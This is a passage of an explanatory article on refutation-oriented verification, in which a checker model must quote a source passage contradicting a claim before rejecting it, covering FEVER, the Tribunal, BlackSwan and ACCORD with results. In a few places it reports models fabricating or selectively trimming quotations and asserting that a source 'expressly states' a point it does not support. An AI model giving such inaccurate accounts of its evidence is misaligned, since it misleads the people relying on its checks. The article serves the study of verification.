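# Refutation-Oriented Verification: Asking Language Models for Evidence Against a Claim and Requiring a Quoted Counterexample Before Rejecting It

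## What is refutation-oriented verification, and what problem does it address?

Refutation-oriented verification is a way of checking the output of language models. A checker, usually another call to a language model, looks for evidence that a statement is false. In the stricter form of the method, the checker must quote a passage that contradicts the statement before rejecting it. The method addresses the difficulty of catching fluent statements that a model's sources do not support. People rarely have time to compare every line with the original, and a model that reviews the statements makes mistakes of its own.

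Suppose a model summarises the minutes of a town council meeting and writes, "The council approved the bridge repair," but the minutes read, "Members agreed to postpone the vote on the bridge repair until April." To catch such mistakes, a developer can send the summary and the minutes to a model again and ask, "Is this right?" The reply can take almost any form, such as a plain yes, a yes with reservations, or a paragraph on how well the summary captures the mood of the meeting. To find out whether the reply is sound, someone has to check the summary against the minutes again.

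The developer can also write, "Find the sentence in the minutes that shows this is wrong, and quote it." The model then has two useful replies: a sentence from the minutes or a report that there is none. The search is finite because the minutes have a fixed number of sentences. A few lines of code can check whether the quoted sentence occurs in the minutes and reject the objection if it doesn't. A person or another model call then has to compare that one sentence with the claim and judge whether they conflict. String matching can confirm that the sentence about April is in the minutes, but not that postponing a vote is incompatible with approving the repair.

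### Three relations and two errors

Here, a claim is a single statement that someone can check on its own, and the source is the text, record or observation they check it against. A source can support a claim, contradict it or leave it unaddressed. The minutes support the claim about the bridge if they contain a vote in favour. They contradict it if they contain the sentence about April, since the two cannot both be true. If they contain only a discussion of the costs, they leave the claim unaddressed, because the council may have approved the repair at another meeting.

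Developers often use "hallucination", the usual name for model output without a basis, for both claims that the source contradicts and claims that it doesn't address. The prompt in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) separates the two. It defines "conflict" as direct contradiction of the passages and "baseless info" as content that the passages neither substantiate nor imply, although it asks for both in a single list. The difference is essential for a method that depends on quotation, because a checker can only quote a passage against a claim that the source contradicts.

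The best-known large-scale attempt to draw this line is *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), a fact-checking dataset of 185,445 short claims. Annotators wrote the claims from Wikipedia sentences and deliberately altered many of them, for instance by negating them or swapping one name for another. Annotators who did not know the original sentence then labelled each claim as supported, refuted or "not enough info". These labels are the three relations, and the source is the introductory sections of Wikipedia pages.

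It is hard to draw a consistent line between sentences that refute a claim and sentences that don't. An annotator might mark "Shakira is Canadian" as refuted by a sentence that describes her as a Colombian singer. Thorne and colleagues advised against this because people can hold two citizenships and annotators should not rely on their own knowledge of the world. A sentence reporting that Canada had denied her citizenship would have been enough. Yet the same paper says that "Fiji's largest island is Kauai" can be refuted by "Kauai is the oldest Hawaiian Island", which contradicts the claim only if the reader knows that Hawaiian islands do not belong to Fiji. Almost no passage contradicts a claim without some background knowledge, and how much to allow is a matter of convention. When five annotators labelled the same claims, their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.68, where 1 is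 perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

A checker commits a false acceptance when it passes a wrong claim and a false rejection when it rejects a correct one. These terms are less ambiguous than "false positive", which researchers use for either error, depending on whether a "positive" in their study is a claim that passes or a fault that the checker reports. A false acceptance leaves a wrong line in the summary, while a false rejection leads a person or program to delete or rewrite a correct line.

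Refutation-oriented verification aims to reduce false acceptance. According to *MARCH* (2026), which proposes a training method against hallucination, verifiers tend to check whether a text is internally coherent more than whether the source supports it, and so they endorse wrong claims. A fluent summary of the council meeting would easily pass a check for coherence.

Careful checks can also miss errors. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo et al., 2026), the source of the term "refutation-oriented", gives the example of an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) whose user asks it to split last night's dinner bill among the people who attended. The agent looks up the amount of the bill and the guest list on the invitation. Both look fine, so it sends the payment requests. But one guest had cancelled by message. The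 agent's checks were accurate, but none led it to look at the messages. The paper calls this kind of checking "confirmation-oriented": the agent confirms the conditions that support an action, then proceeds. In a refutation check, the agent starts by asking how the action could be wrong. One obvious possibility is that someone on the list did not attend, which gives the agent a reason to check the messages.

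### The direction of the search and the quotation rule

The method has two parts, which a developer can use separately. The first is to ask the model to search for evidence against a claim instead of evidence for it. The second is the quotation rule, under which a rejection counts only if it comes with a quoted counterexample, a passage copied from the source that cannot be true if the claim is true. Searching for evidence against a claim is meant to reduce false acceptances, but a model told to find faults may report faults that do not exist. The quotation rule is mainly meant to reduce the false rejections that result.

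BlackSwan, a procedure from Oh and colleagues, has the model look for evidence against a claim but does not require it to quote that evidence. The agent pauses before any action that would change something in the user's accounts or files. The model predicts what the action should achieve, lists specific ways the prediction could fail, and tests each suspicion against what it has already observed or against new read-only look-ups. If the observations confirm even one suspicion, the agent withholds the action and drafts another. A suspicion that the observations can neither confirm nor dismiss does not stop the action. The verdicts must therefore rest on observations, but the model does not have to copy out the decisive one, and no program checks a quotation against the record. BlackSwan's results can therefore provide evidence about the combined effect of searching for failures and having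 access to new information, but not about the effect of requiring quotations.

FEVER, by contrast, doesn't favor either direction when it asks a system to label a claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough info". Thorne and colleagues counted "supported" or "refuted" as correct only if the system also returned the right evidence sentences. "Not enough info" needs no evidence, according to the task definition in *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020). FEVER is stricter than the quotation rule in one respect, because it requires evidence both for supporting and for refuting a claim, whereas the quotation rule requires it only for rejecting one.

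The best system that Thorne and colleagues built labeled 50.91% of claims correctly when they scored only the label, and 31.87% when they also required the right evidence. So for roughly 19 claims in every 100, the system had the right label without the right evidence, which a check of the label alone would miss. Some lucky hits are to be expected, since random guessing would get about 33% of the labels right. The system is a simple one from 2018 that ranked sentences largely by the words they shared with the claim, so its scores don't show what current models can do.

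Some of that gap may come from the answer key. When expert annotators searched all of Wikipedia without a suggested time limit, they found that the regular annotators had recorded only about 72% of the usable evidence. A system could therefore return a valid sentence and still be marked wrong. To address this, the organisers of a competition based on the dataset annotated the unlisted evidence that participants' systems retrieved and added it to the test set, as *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018) describes. About 17% of the claims also needed more than one sentence of evidence, and 12% needed sentences from different pages. A rule that accepts only a single quoted sentence would make some false claims impossible to reject.

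The 2018 FEVER system picked its evidence from a list of existing sentences, so it could pick the wrong ones but could not invent any. A language model used as a checker today writes its quotation word by word and may alter or fabricate it. The quotation rule therefore has to include looking up the quotation in the source.

### Origins of the idea

The preference for refutation goes back to the philosopher of science Karl Popper. He started from general statements such as "all swans are white". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that no number of white swans can conclusively verify this statement, but one black swan can show it to be false. The reverse is true of statements that something exists. Seeing one unicorn would prove that unicorns exist, but failing to see one in a particular place wouldn't rule them out elsewhere. Popper concluded that scientific theories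 are distinguished by being open to refutation, and that scientists should make honest attempts to refute the theories they hold.

Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Falsify?*, put this into a form that a program can work with. A claim, in their definition, consists of conditions H and a proposition P, and it is true if every input x that meets the conditions also satisfies the proposition:

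H(x) ⟹ P(x)

A counterexample is an input x* for which H(x*) is true and P(x*) is false. Sinha and colleagues apply this to code from programming contests, where the claim is that a given program solves the problem for every permitted input. A validator script confirms that x* is permitted, and the claim is refuted if the program's output for x* differs from that of a program known to be correct. The check requires no human judgement. They contrast this with fact-checking, where it is much less clear what makes a statement true.

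Most claims in a summary or a chat answer do not have this general form, so Popper's argument applies to them only partly. "The council approved the bridge repair" is about a single event. One sentence in the minutes can support it as decisively as another could contradict it, so logic alone gives no reason to look for contradicting evidence rather than supporting evidence. The asymmetry does apply to a claim such as "Nobody at the meeting objected to the repair", which covers everyone present and which a single quoted objection would refute.

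The quotation rule handles claims of existence poorly. Suppose the summary says "The minutes mention a safety inspection", and they do not. A checker can reject the claim only by reading all the minutes and finding no inspection, which leaves it no sentence to quote as a counterexample. If it follows the rule strictly, it has to let the false claim stand. How a developer should treat claims that the source doesn't address is a question of the burden of proof, meaning which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive.

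Popper also accepted that an apparent refutation can be disputed, because the observation behind it may reflect measurement error or observer bias. Quoted passages have the same weakness. The sentence about April is genuine and conflicts with the claim, but it is misleading if members returned to the item at the end of the evening and voted after all.

The method also has roots in psychology. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 conformed to a rule, which they had to discover by proposing other sets of three. After each set, he told them whether it conformed. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order", but most students began with a narrower idea, typically "increasing by two", and proposed sets that matched it. Since every such set also fits the real rule, Wason kept telling them that their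 sets conformed. Only six students announced the correct rule at their first attempt; 22 announced a wrong one, and one never announced any. The six had proposed eight sets on average before announcing a rule, while the 22 had proposed fewer than four. For every set compatible with their own stated reasons, the six had also tried 1.79 incompatible ones, compared with 0.24 among the 22. After Wason told a student that a rule was incorrect, the next set still fitted that rule in more than half of the cases.

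Trying cases that one expects to fit is often a good strategy under realistic conditions, and such a test can itself refute the guess, as Klayman and Ha (1987) showed in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*. Matching cases could never expose the mistake in Wason's task because he had designed it so that the obvious guesses lay entirely inside the true rule. If the rule had been "three even numbers", a student who tested "increasing by two" with 1, 3, 5 would have heard a no and dropped the idea at once. Looking for confirmation in a document can also turn up contrary evidence. A checker that turns to the item on the bridge repair to confirm the approval will probably come across the sentence about April. Confirmation is most likely to fail when the contrary evidence is somewhere a checker would not look while trying to confirm the claim, as with the dinner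 guest who cancelled.

In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) found that prompting people to consider the opposite possibility reduced bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. They ran two experiments, one on how people take in new evidence about social issues and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer later studied anchoring, the tendency of an initial figure to influence an estimate, and found that the figure affected experts less once they had listed arguments against it. The two instructions in the 1984 experiments resemble asking a model to check a summary carefully and asking it for the sentence that proves the summary wrong. The resemblance is only suggestive, since the subjects were people and were told what to consider but didn't have to produce a passage.

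## How does a refutation check work, step by step?

Refutation checks vary, and the procedure below combines steps from several published systems. The system closest to the full procedure is the Tribunal, which Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues tested on 300 real-world claims in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026). In the Tribunal, two model calls propose quotations for or against a claim, a program checks that the quotations are genuine, and another model call, the auditor, judges what they show.

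1. Split the output into claims that someone could check one at a time.
2. For each claim, write down what the source would have to contain for the claim to be false.
3. Search the source for it.
4. Copy each passage found, word for word, or report that there is none.
5. Let a program look up every quotation in the source and discard those it cannot find.
6. Give the claim and the remaining passages to a separate model call, which judges whether they can all be true together.
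7. If they cannot, return "contradicted". Otherwise search for a passage that establishes the claim and put it through the same two tests. Return "supported" if it passes and "undecided" if nothing does.

The quotation rule needs only the first six steps. The last step is included because failing to find counterevidence does not show that a claim is true.

An invented example shows the steps at work. Suppose the source is this six-sentence report of a drug trial:

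1. The trial enrolled 240 adults with asthma at two hospitals.
2. Doctors gave the drug to 120 of them and a placebo to the other 120.
3. Treatment lasted twelve weeks.
4. Patients taking the drug had fewer attacks than the others in the first month, but by week twelve the two groups did not differ.
5. Eighteen patients taking the drug stopped early because of side effects.
6. No patient died during the trial.

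A model has summarised the report, and the summary contains four claims:

- In the first month, patients taking the drug had fewer attacks than patients taking the placebo.
- One patient died during the trial.
- Fewer than one in ten patients taking the drug stopped early because of side effects.
- The drug prevents asthma attacks in children.

### From a claim to a possible counterexample

Splitting a compound claim matters because a rejection applies to all of it. In the same study, Pavlíček and colleagues also tested single judges prompted to refute a compound claim if a passage contradicts any part of it. If a passage contradicts only the second part of "Treatment lasted twelve weeks and one patient died," the correct statement about the length of treatment is rejected along with the wrong one about deaths. The judge prompt in *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) has the model break a claim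 into subclaims and assess the evidence for each.

But a careless split can change a claim. If the claim about side effects loses the words "taking the drug", it becomes "Fewer than one in ten patients stopped early because of side effects". The report no longer contradicts the claim, because 18 out of 240 is 7.5% and the report doesn't include the number of placebo patients who stopped.

The checker writes down what would make the claim false to determine what to look for. The original claim about side effects would be false if 10% or more of the patients who took the drug stopped taking it. The checker therefore needs the number of patients who took the drug and the number who stopped, which are in different sentences.

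The model can read all of a six-sentence source, but a longer one needs a search tool, and a decisive passage may not resemble the claim. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) gives the invented claim "The founder of Acme was born in France", which takes three passages to settle: Mira founded Acme, Mira was born in Alder, and Alder is a city in France. The only content word that the passage about Alder shares with the claim is "France". If Alder were in Belgium, the three passages would refute the claim and be just as hard to find. In the same study, a fact-checker's accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points, depending on the dataset, when it was given the full collections, which included some twenty million Wikipedia passages, instead of small collections of hand-picked evidence. "Undecided" can therefore mean that the source doesn't address the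 claim or that the search missed the passage.

### Matching the quotation to the source

Models are bad at checking whether a text contains particular words, which a program can do reliably with a string search. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether models can detect when a legal citation points to a page that doesn't support the proposition. In about two-thirds of the cases where a model wrongly accepted the citation, it also wrote that the page "expressly states" or "directly supports" the point. Some of the hard cases included a verbatim quotation attributed to the cited page. In 92% of the cases of this kind that GPT-5 wrongly accepted, the quoted words were not on the page.

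The simplest test is whether the quotation appears in the source character for character. That would reject accurate quotations that differ only by a curly apostrophe or a line break, so programs usually normalise both texts first. The Tribunal's code converts typographic quotation marks and dashes to their plain forms and collapses runs of spaces. It then keeps a quotation only if it appears as one unbroken span in the cited passage and has at least two words and eight characters. Text extracted from PDF files needs more repair. The matcher in *ResearchQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about scientific papers, has to handle words hyphenated at line ends and stray spaces inside words, and as a last resort it removes all spaces before comparing.

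The choice of normalisation can change the results a good deal. In a test on ten parent-teacher interviews, *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) found 46.9% of GPT-5.4's quotations in the transcripts, and 59.4% after also ignoring differences in punctuation. But stripping all punctuation can hide real differences in meaning, such as that between "1.5 mg" and "15 mg".

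Models also join separate passages into one quotation. In *GRACE* (2026), a dataset of questions on Canadian law, the model often quoted the opening words of a provision together with the relevant subparagraph and left out the text between. Lawyers quote statutes this way, but a plain substring test would have treated these quotations as fabricated, so GRACE accepts "assembled" quotations if every fragment occurs verbatim in the act. This rule would be risky in the drug trial, because it would accept "Eighteen patients taking the drug … died during the trial" as long as both fragments occur somewhere in the report, which they do. The Tribunal's prompt forbids ellipses and requires separate passages to be quoted separately, which is safer when a quotation will be used to reject something.

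Some systems measure how much of a quotation matches. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *RLSeek*, use the ratio

LCS(Q, D) / |Q|

where Q is the quotation, D is the source, |Q| is the length of the quotation, and LCS(Q, D) is the length of the longest common substring, meaning the longest unbroken run of text that occurs in both. The ratio is 1 if the whole quotation occurs in the source, and it falls as the longest copied stretch gets shorter. It is undefined for an empty quotation, which RLSeek treats as invalid. Huang and colleagues chose the measure because it is cheap, needs no model and responds directly to copied wording. They use it to penalise inexact quotations while training a hallucination detector, so they need no cut-off. A checker that uses the ratio to accept or discard quotations does need one.

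A cut-off below 1 is dangerous because it can accept a fabricated quotation that reverses the meaning of the source. Suppose a checker objects to the correct claim "Nobody died" with the 34-character quotation "One patient died during the trial." The actual sentence is "No patient died during the trial." The longest run of characters the two share starts at the space before "patient" and has 31 characters, so the ratio is 31/34, or about 0.91.

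Now suppose the checker quotes "Eighteen patients on the drug stopped early because of side effects." The report has "taking the drug", so the change is harmless. But it comes partway through the sentence and splits the match in two, so the longest run has only 48 of the quotation's 68 characters, a ratio of about 0.71. Any cut-off between 0.71 and 0.91 would accept the fabrication and discard the faithful paraphrase, because the ratio measures copying, and changing one word can alter the meaning a great deal or not at all.

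Looser tests carry the same risk. *mimeo* (2026), a pipeline that turns experts' public material into instructions for agents, tries an exact match first and then accepts any passage with a similarity of at least 0.82. It accepts quotations shorter than 20 characters without checking them, because short strings are hard to match reliably, so a counterexample as short as "One patient died" would go unchecked. Comparing embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning, would be worse for this purpose. ResearchQA avoids them because a fabricated quotation on the right topic would pass. For a rejection, it seems best to require an exact match after light normalisation and to let the model try again if a quotation fails.

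### Judging whether the passage contradicts the claim

A quotation can match its source exactly and still be irrelevant to the claim. In the Tribunal study, Pavlíček and colleagues tested whether the system would abstain when it had no evidence. They gave it the claim "Being vegan for a year saves 365 animals" with only passages written for other claims. One passage attributed an unrelated statement to React 365, a prank website. Both proposing calls quoted it as evidence against the vegan claim, apparently because of the shared number, and the auditor agreed that it identified the claim's source as a prank website. Because the quotation was genuine, the code returned "refuted". When a larger model from the same family did the auditing, it found no relation between the passage and the claim, and the system abstained.

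In the drug trial example, a checker might make a similar mistake with the claim about children by quoting "The trial enrolled 240 adults with asthma at two hospitals" as a counterexample. The quote is genuine and relevant, since it means the trial offers no evidence about children. But it doesn't contradict the claim, because a drug tested only on adults may still work in children.

A checker can also quote selectively. For example, it could try to refute the claim that the drug reduced attacks in the first month by quoting "the two groups did not differ". These words appear verbatim in the report, so their LCS ratio is 1, and they seem to refute the claim when read alone. The full sentence shows that they refer to week twelve and that the claim is correct. A program can prevent this mistake by expanding every quotation to the full sentence before the judge sees it, but this would not help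 if the qualification were in the next paragraph.

A quotation can pass the matching test without fully supporting the claim it accompanies. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked fourteen models to answer 222 clinical questions from medical guidelines and back each claim with verbatim quotations. For claude-opus-5, 98.0% of the claims had at least one quotation that passed the matching test, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. Most of the rest had partial support. One answer, for example, recommended aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy and quoted a passage about aspirin that did not mention when to start.

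Most counterexamples would not necessarily fail in the same way, because a supporting quotation has to cover every detail of a claim, whereas a counterexample only has to conflict with one. To refute a claim in the Tribunal, the auditor must copy the words of the claim that are wrong and quote the text that conflicts with them.

Designers disagree about how much the judge should see. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026), one model investigates an agent's work and proposes findings. A program compares exact values with the record, and a separate model call checks findings that need interpretation. This call sees only the finding and the cited content, so that the investigator's reasoning cannot influence it. Removing this call lowered the system's F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed faults and false alarms, by 0.03 from 0.96. The extra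 check therefore helps somewhat, but the paper did not test a checker that could read the investigator's reasoning, so it is unclear whether hiding that reasoning helps.

The Tribunal's auditor sees more of the source, including the passages around each quotation, so it can detect selective quotation. The code hides which model call proposed the quotation and whether it was meant to support or refute the claim. A finding counts only if the auditor independently reaches the same conclusion about whether the quotation supports or refutes the claim. With the same 9-billion-parameter model in every role, 208 of 388 proposed findings were accepted. Of the other 180, the auditor found neither support nor refutation in 129 and the opposite relation in 27, and fixed rules in the code blocked 24.

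The auditor, which judges the quotations, affects the verdict more than the proposers, which find them. Two versions of the Tribunal with the same auditor but different proposers agreed on 85% to 95% of the claims. Two versions with the same proposers but auditors of different sizes agreed on only 72% to 75%. If only one strong model is available, it is probably best used for the conflict test, although the larger auditors in this study did not produce more reliable verdicts than the smaller one.

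### The prompt and the results

For the drug trial, the prompt for the refutation search could be as short as this:

> Here are a claim and a report. First write what the report would have to contain for the claim to be false. Then look for it. If you find it, copy every sentence needed to show the conflict, whole and word for word, each as a separate quotation. If you do not find it, answer NONE. Missing information is not a conflict. Use only facts from the report.

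The table shows what a check that works correctly would return for each claim.

| Claim | What would make it false | Output of the refutation search | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer attacks on the drug in the first month | As many attacks or more on the drug in that month | NONE | Supported, after the confirmation search returns the sentence about attacks |
| One patient died | Any other number of deaths | "No patient died during the trial." | Contradicted |
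| Fewer than one in ten on the drug stopped because of side effects | A share of 10% or more | "Doctors gave the drug to 120 of them and a placebo to the other 120." "Eighteen patients taking the drug stopped early because of side effects." | Contradicted, since 18 out of 120 is 15% |
| The drug prevents attacks in children | A finding that it does not prevent them | NONE | Undecided |

A simple implementation is most likely to make a mistake on the claim about side effects. Neither sentence contradicts that claim on its own, so the check fails if the program accepts only one quotation or if the judge sees the quotations one by one. The judge also has to do the division, though a developer could have the model extract the two numbers and leave the arithmetic to a program.

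The procedure stops as soon as it finds a valid counterexample, so it would miss a contradiction within the report. Always searching for both supporting and refuting evidence would reveal such contradictions. In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) ask a model separately whether it can verify a statement and whether it can refute it. The answer is clear if the model can do only one of these, but its knowledge is inconsistent if it can do both and incomplete if it can do neither. On two question-answering benchmarks, this raised the macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over the possible labels) by about six percentage points compared with a single judgement. One drawback was that the system abstained on inconsistent and uncertain cases. The model relied on its own memory and quoted nothing, so the result does not test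 the quotation rule.

A prompt also has to define what counts as a refutation, and developers disagree about the definition. The verification prompt in *LLMpedia* (2026) allows "refuted" only when the evidence contains a statement that is logically incompatible with the claim, such as a different founding year. If the evidence does not address the claim, the verdict must be "insufficient". The definition in *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) also counts a claim as refuted when a thorough search finds nothing to support it. Under that definition, the claim about children would probably be marked refuted even though no quotation contradicts it.

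### A judge that demands a concrete counterexample

A judge can also report that it is unsure. The judge in *LLM-as-an-Improver* (Tomihari and Ichikawa, 2026) examines a proposed solution to a programming or reasoning problem one criterion at a time. Some criteria are fixed. A model writes others before it sees any solution, and for each of these it lists the kinds of evidence that would show a violation. The prompt describes the judge as a "skeptical falsification auditor" and allows three verdicts. "Satisfied" requires concrete cited support, "violated" requires a concrete cited counterexample, and "unknown" covers missing or ambiguous evidence.

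The judge receives a numbered list of exact extracts from the solution and the test results and cites them by number, so it cannot misquote them. If a verdict of "satisfied" or "violated" comes without valid evidence, the program changes it to "unknown". As in FEVER's scoring, approval requires evidence as well as rejection. One weakness compared with the full procedure is that the same model call picks the evidence and decides what it shows, so a verdict that cites a genuine but irrelevant extract could be accepted.

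The program reads the judge's confidence from the probabilities the model assigns to the three possible verdict letters. If these are q_S for satisfied, q_V for violated and q_U for unknown, the weight of a judgement is

w = g × (1 − q_U) × (1 − H(q) / log 3)

g is 1 if the judgement is based on the available evidence and 0 if it is not. H(q) is the entropy of the three probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread. It is 0 when one verdict has probability 1 and log 3 when all three are equally likely. A judgement therefore has no weight if it is not based on the evidence, and little weight if the three probabilities are nearly equal.

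The weights then enter a score p between 0 and 1 for each criterion:

p = sigmoid( logit(π) + Σ w × log( (q_S + ε) / (q_V + ε) ) )

The sum runs over repeated judgements of the same criterion, π is the starting score, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Logit turns a score into log-odds, which can be added, and sigmoid turns the total back into a score. For example, if the starting score is 0.5 and the model assigns 80% to "violated" and 10% to each of the other two options in a single judgement with valid evidence, the weight is about 0.38 and the score falls to 0.31. If the model instead assigns 98% to "violated" and 1% to each of the others, the weight is 0.89 and the score falls to about 0.02. Without valid evidence, the score stays at 0.5 regardless of the model's confidence.

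An unproved objection can still lower a solution's score. The program multiplies the scores of the required criteria, so three criteria that stay at 0.5 reduce the total to 0.125 even if every other score is 1. A rival solution with evidence of success on those three criteria would rank far higher. Tomihari and Ichikawa describe the formula as a heuristic and do not claim that the scores are real probabilities.

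The paper's benchmark results do not measure the effect of demanding a counterexample. They come from a larger system that ranks several solutions, uses the judge's findings to write new ones and then chooses again. In sixteen comparisons with a method that only ranks the original solutions, the system won nine, tied four and lost three. The two methods also use different judges, and no version of the system was tested without the evidence requirement.

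Such a requirement can also lower accuracy. In their study of where fact-checking errors arise, Pavlíček and colleagues used rules that change a verdict to "not enough information" when the judge's own assessment of the passages does not support it. One claim held that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The judge found the sentence that refutes this and reasoned correctly, but entered "supported" as its verdict. Because no passage supported the claim, the rules changed the verdict to "not enough information", and the correct refutation was lost. On AVeriTeC, a dataset of real-world claims, the rules lowered accuracy by six percentage points to 65.0%. They apply to approvals as well as rejections, so the quotation rule alone might lower accuracy less.

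The Tribunal has a stricter rule for numbers: the claim itself must include the period being compared. One test claim was that "tourism forms 24% of Kenya's GDP", while the evidence put the share at 10%, 10.9% and 8.2%. In one version of the Tribunal, both proposing calls quoted these figures and the auditor agreed that they refuted the claim. The code blocked the finding because the claim did not include a year, so the system abstained. The five other versions also abstained. Three of the single judges, which did not have this rule, rejected the claim.

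## Does looking for evidence against a claim catch more errors than looking for evidence for it?

In the most direct test so far, looking for evidence against something worked better than looking for evidence for it, but only when the checker wrote down its suspicions before investigating them. That test, the BlackSwan study by Oh and colleagues, examined actions that an agent proposes, such as sending a payment, rather than statements in a text. Studies of textual claims have found smaller gains, and most of them also changed other things besides the direction of the search.

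### How BlackSwan and ACCORD check an action

Oh and colleagues ran most of their experiments on AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday applications, including email, a phone, a shop and a payment service. The agent operates them by writing short pieces of Python code. Code that only reads information runs immediately, but code that would change something first goes through three steps, called expect, suspect and test.

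In the expect step, the model states in at most 500 characters what the code should achieve. The statement covers only this piece of code, so that unfinished parts of the task do not count against the code.

In the suspect step, the model lists up to five ways the statement could be false. The prompt gives five kinds of failure to consider: the code acts on the wrong object, misses some objects, uses a wrong value or operation, overlooks something already in the account (such as items left in a shopping cart), or ignores part of the request. It must be possible to settle each suspicion by looking at the applications. The model makes no new look-ups during this step, and the list cannot change afterward. Oh and colleagues took this separation between suspecting and checking from POPPER, a system in which agents test scientific hypotheses by trying to falsify them.

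In the test step, the model gets the list of suspicions back and can run up to 50 read-only look-ups before ruling on them. It must mark each suspicion as confirmed, dismissed or, if no look-up can settle it, deferred. Only a confirmed suspicion blocks the code and makes the agent draft a replacement. The replacement goes through the same steps, but after three redrafts the program runs the latest version even if the check has rejected it.

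Only the suspect step is one-sided. In the test step, Oh and colleagues instruct the model to investigate "in either direction", without defending the code or assuming the suspicion is true. To confirm a suspicion about the wording of the request, the model must quote a line from the documentation or an earlier output. No program checks the quote against its source, and Oh and colleagues did not measure the effect of this rule separately.

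The main alternative in their experiments is the confirmation check from *ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026). A second model call intercepts each action that would change something. It lists the constraints in the user's request, checks that the action satisfies them and that the agent's assumptions hold, and then approves or rejects the action. It can use what the agent has already seen or make its own read-only look-ups. It rejects only if an observation reveals a conflict, and its prompt includes the instruction to "default to APPROVE" when the evidence is inconclusive. ACCORD can also find errors, because a search for confirmation sometimes turns up contrary evidence.

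In one AppWorld task, the BlackSwan checker found a cancellation email that the ACCORD checker missed. The user wanted to disable alarms for work meetings that coworkers had cancelled by email. Both agents searched the mailbox for "cancel meeting", found two cancellations and proposed to delete one of the alarms. Both checkers flagged that the user had said "disable". The ACCORD checker later searched for "cancel", found no further cancelled meetings and let the agent finish. The BlackSwan checker allowed for other wording, searched for phrases such as "postpone" and "cannot make", and found a third email with the subject "Skip this time?". Oh and colleagues picked this example, and it comes from one run of each system, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often it matters.

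### Results and cost

AppWorld has 417 "challenge" tasks, which need longer sequences of actions and more coordination between applications than its 168 normal tasks. A task counts as completed only if the agent's work passes all of the task's automatic tests. The agent with BlackSwan completed 84.7% of the challenge tasks when it used Qwen3.5-27B with "thinking", meaning that the model reasons at length before it answers. The best baseline, ACCORD, completed 69.8%, and the same model without any check completed 58.4%. On the normal tasks, BlackSwan reached 88.3% and ACCORD 81.5%.

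The 69.8% for ACCORD is the result that Jiang and colleagues published. They had released no code, so Oh and colleagues also rebuilt ACCORD from its description and had to choose the agent's base prompt, the number of look-ups per check and other details themselves. Their version completed 63.5% of the challenge tasks when the agent's prompt contained one worked example, as it did for every method in the main comparison, and 71.9% when it contained three. BlackSwan's lead is 12.8 points over the three-example version, compared with 14.9 over the published result.

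The correction to BlackSwan's lead is larger with thinking switched off. BlackSwan then completed 81.5%, 25.2 points more than the best baseline with one worked example. ACCORD reached 69.3% with three examples, which cuts the lead to about 12 points. BlackSwan's own result barely depended on the number of examples.

The next table compares five models on the challenge tasks with thinking turned on. All ACCORD results are from the rebuilt version, and costs are given as multiples of the unchecked agent's token cost.

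| Model | No check | ACCORD | BlackSwan | Cost of ACCORD | Cost of BlackSwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 58.4% | 63.5% | 84.7% | 2.7× | 9.4× |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 53.0% | 63.1% | 73.9% | 2.3× | 5.8× |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 77.5% | 76.7% | 83.5% | 1.9× | 8.9× |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 15.8% | 13.7% | 34.8% | 1.9× | 3.2× |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.2% | 8.6% | 27.6% | 1.8× | 2.3× |

BlackSwan did best with every model, while ACCORD did worse than no check with three of the five. The first row averages three runs, but the others are single runs, so small differences in them mean little.

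At the same token prices, Qwen3.5-27B used about 45 cents' worth of tokens per challenge task with BlackSwan, 13 cents with ACCORD and 5 cents without a check. Most of BlackSwan's cost comes from text the model rereads at each of its many calls. Longer reasoning does not explain BlackSwan's higher completion rate. With thinking off, BlackSwan generated fewer tokens per task than ACCORD did with thinking on (7,300 against 10,500) and still completed 18 points more of the tasks.

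The evidence is weaker outside AppWorld. On WebShop, a simulated online store, BlackSwan raised the success rate from 38.1% to 50.8%. The prompts for the check also described how the store works, for instance that every task had been written for a product in the catalogue, and this may have helped. There is no ACCORD result on WebShop for comparison. On ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, all the methods scored between 98.8% and 99.5%, too close to the maximum to show which works better.

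### How much of the gain comes from direction?

Comparing the complete BlackSwan and ACCORD systems cannot show what looking for counterevidence contributes, because they differ in much more than whether they look for evidence for or against a claim. Before it acts, the BlackSwan agent fills in a table that matches the words of the request to the available operations. A program stops it from calling any operation whose documentation it has not read. When it proposes to end the task, it receives a special prompt to identify which part of the request is still undone.

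Oh and colleagues compared four versions of BlackSwan on the challenge tasks with thinking off. In two versions the checker asked how the action could be wrong, and in the other two it asked what had to hold for the action to be right. One version of each kind wrote a fixed list of points before investigating, while the other formed its points while investigating.

| Tasks completed | Points fixed in advance | Points formed while testing | Difference |
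|---|---|---|---|
| Refutation | 81.6% | 72.7% | 8.9 |
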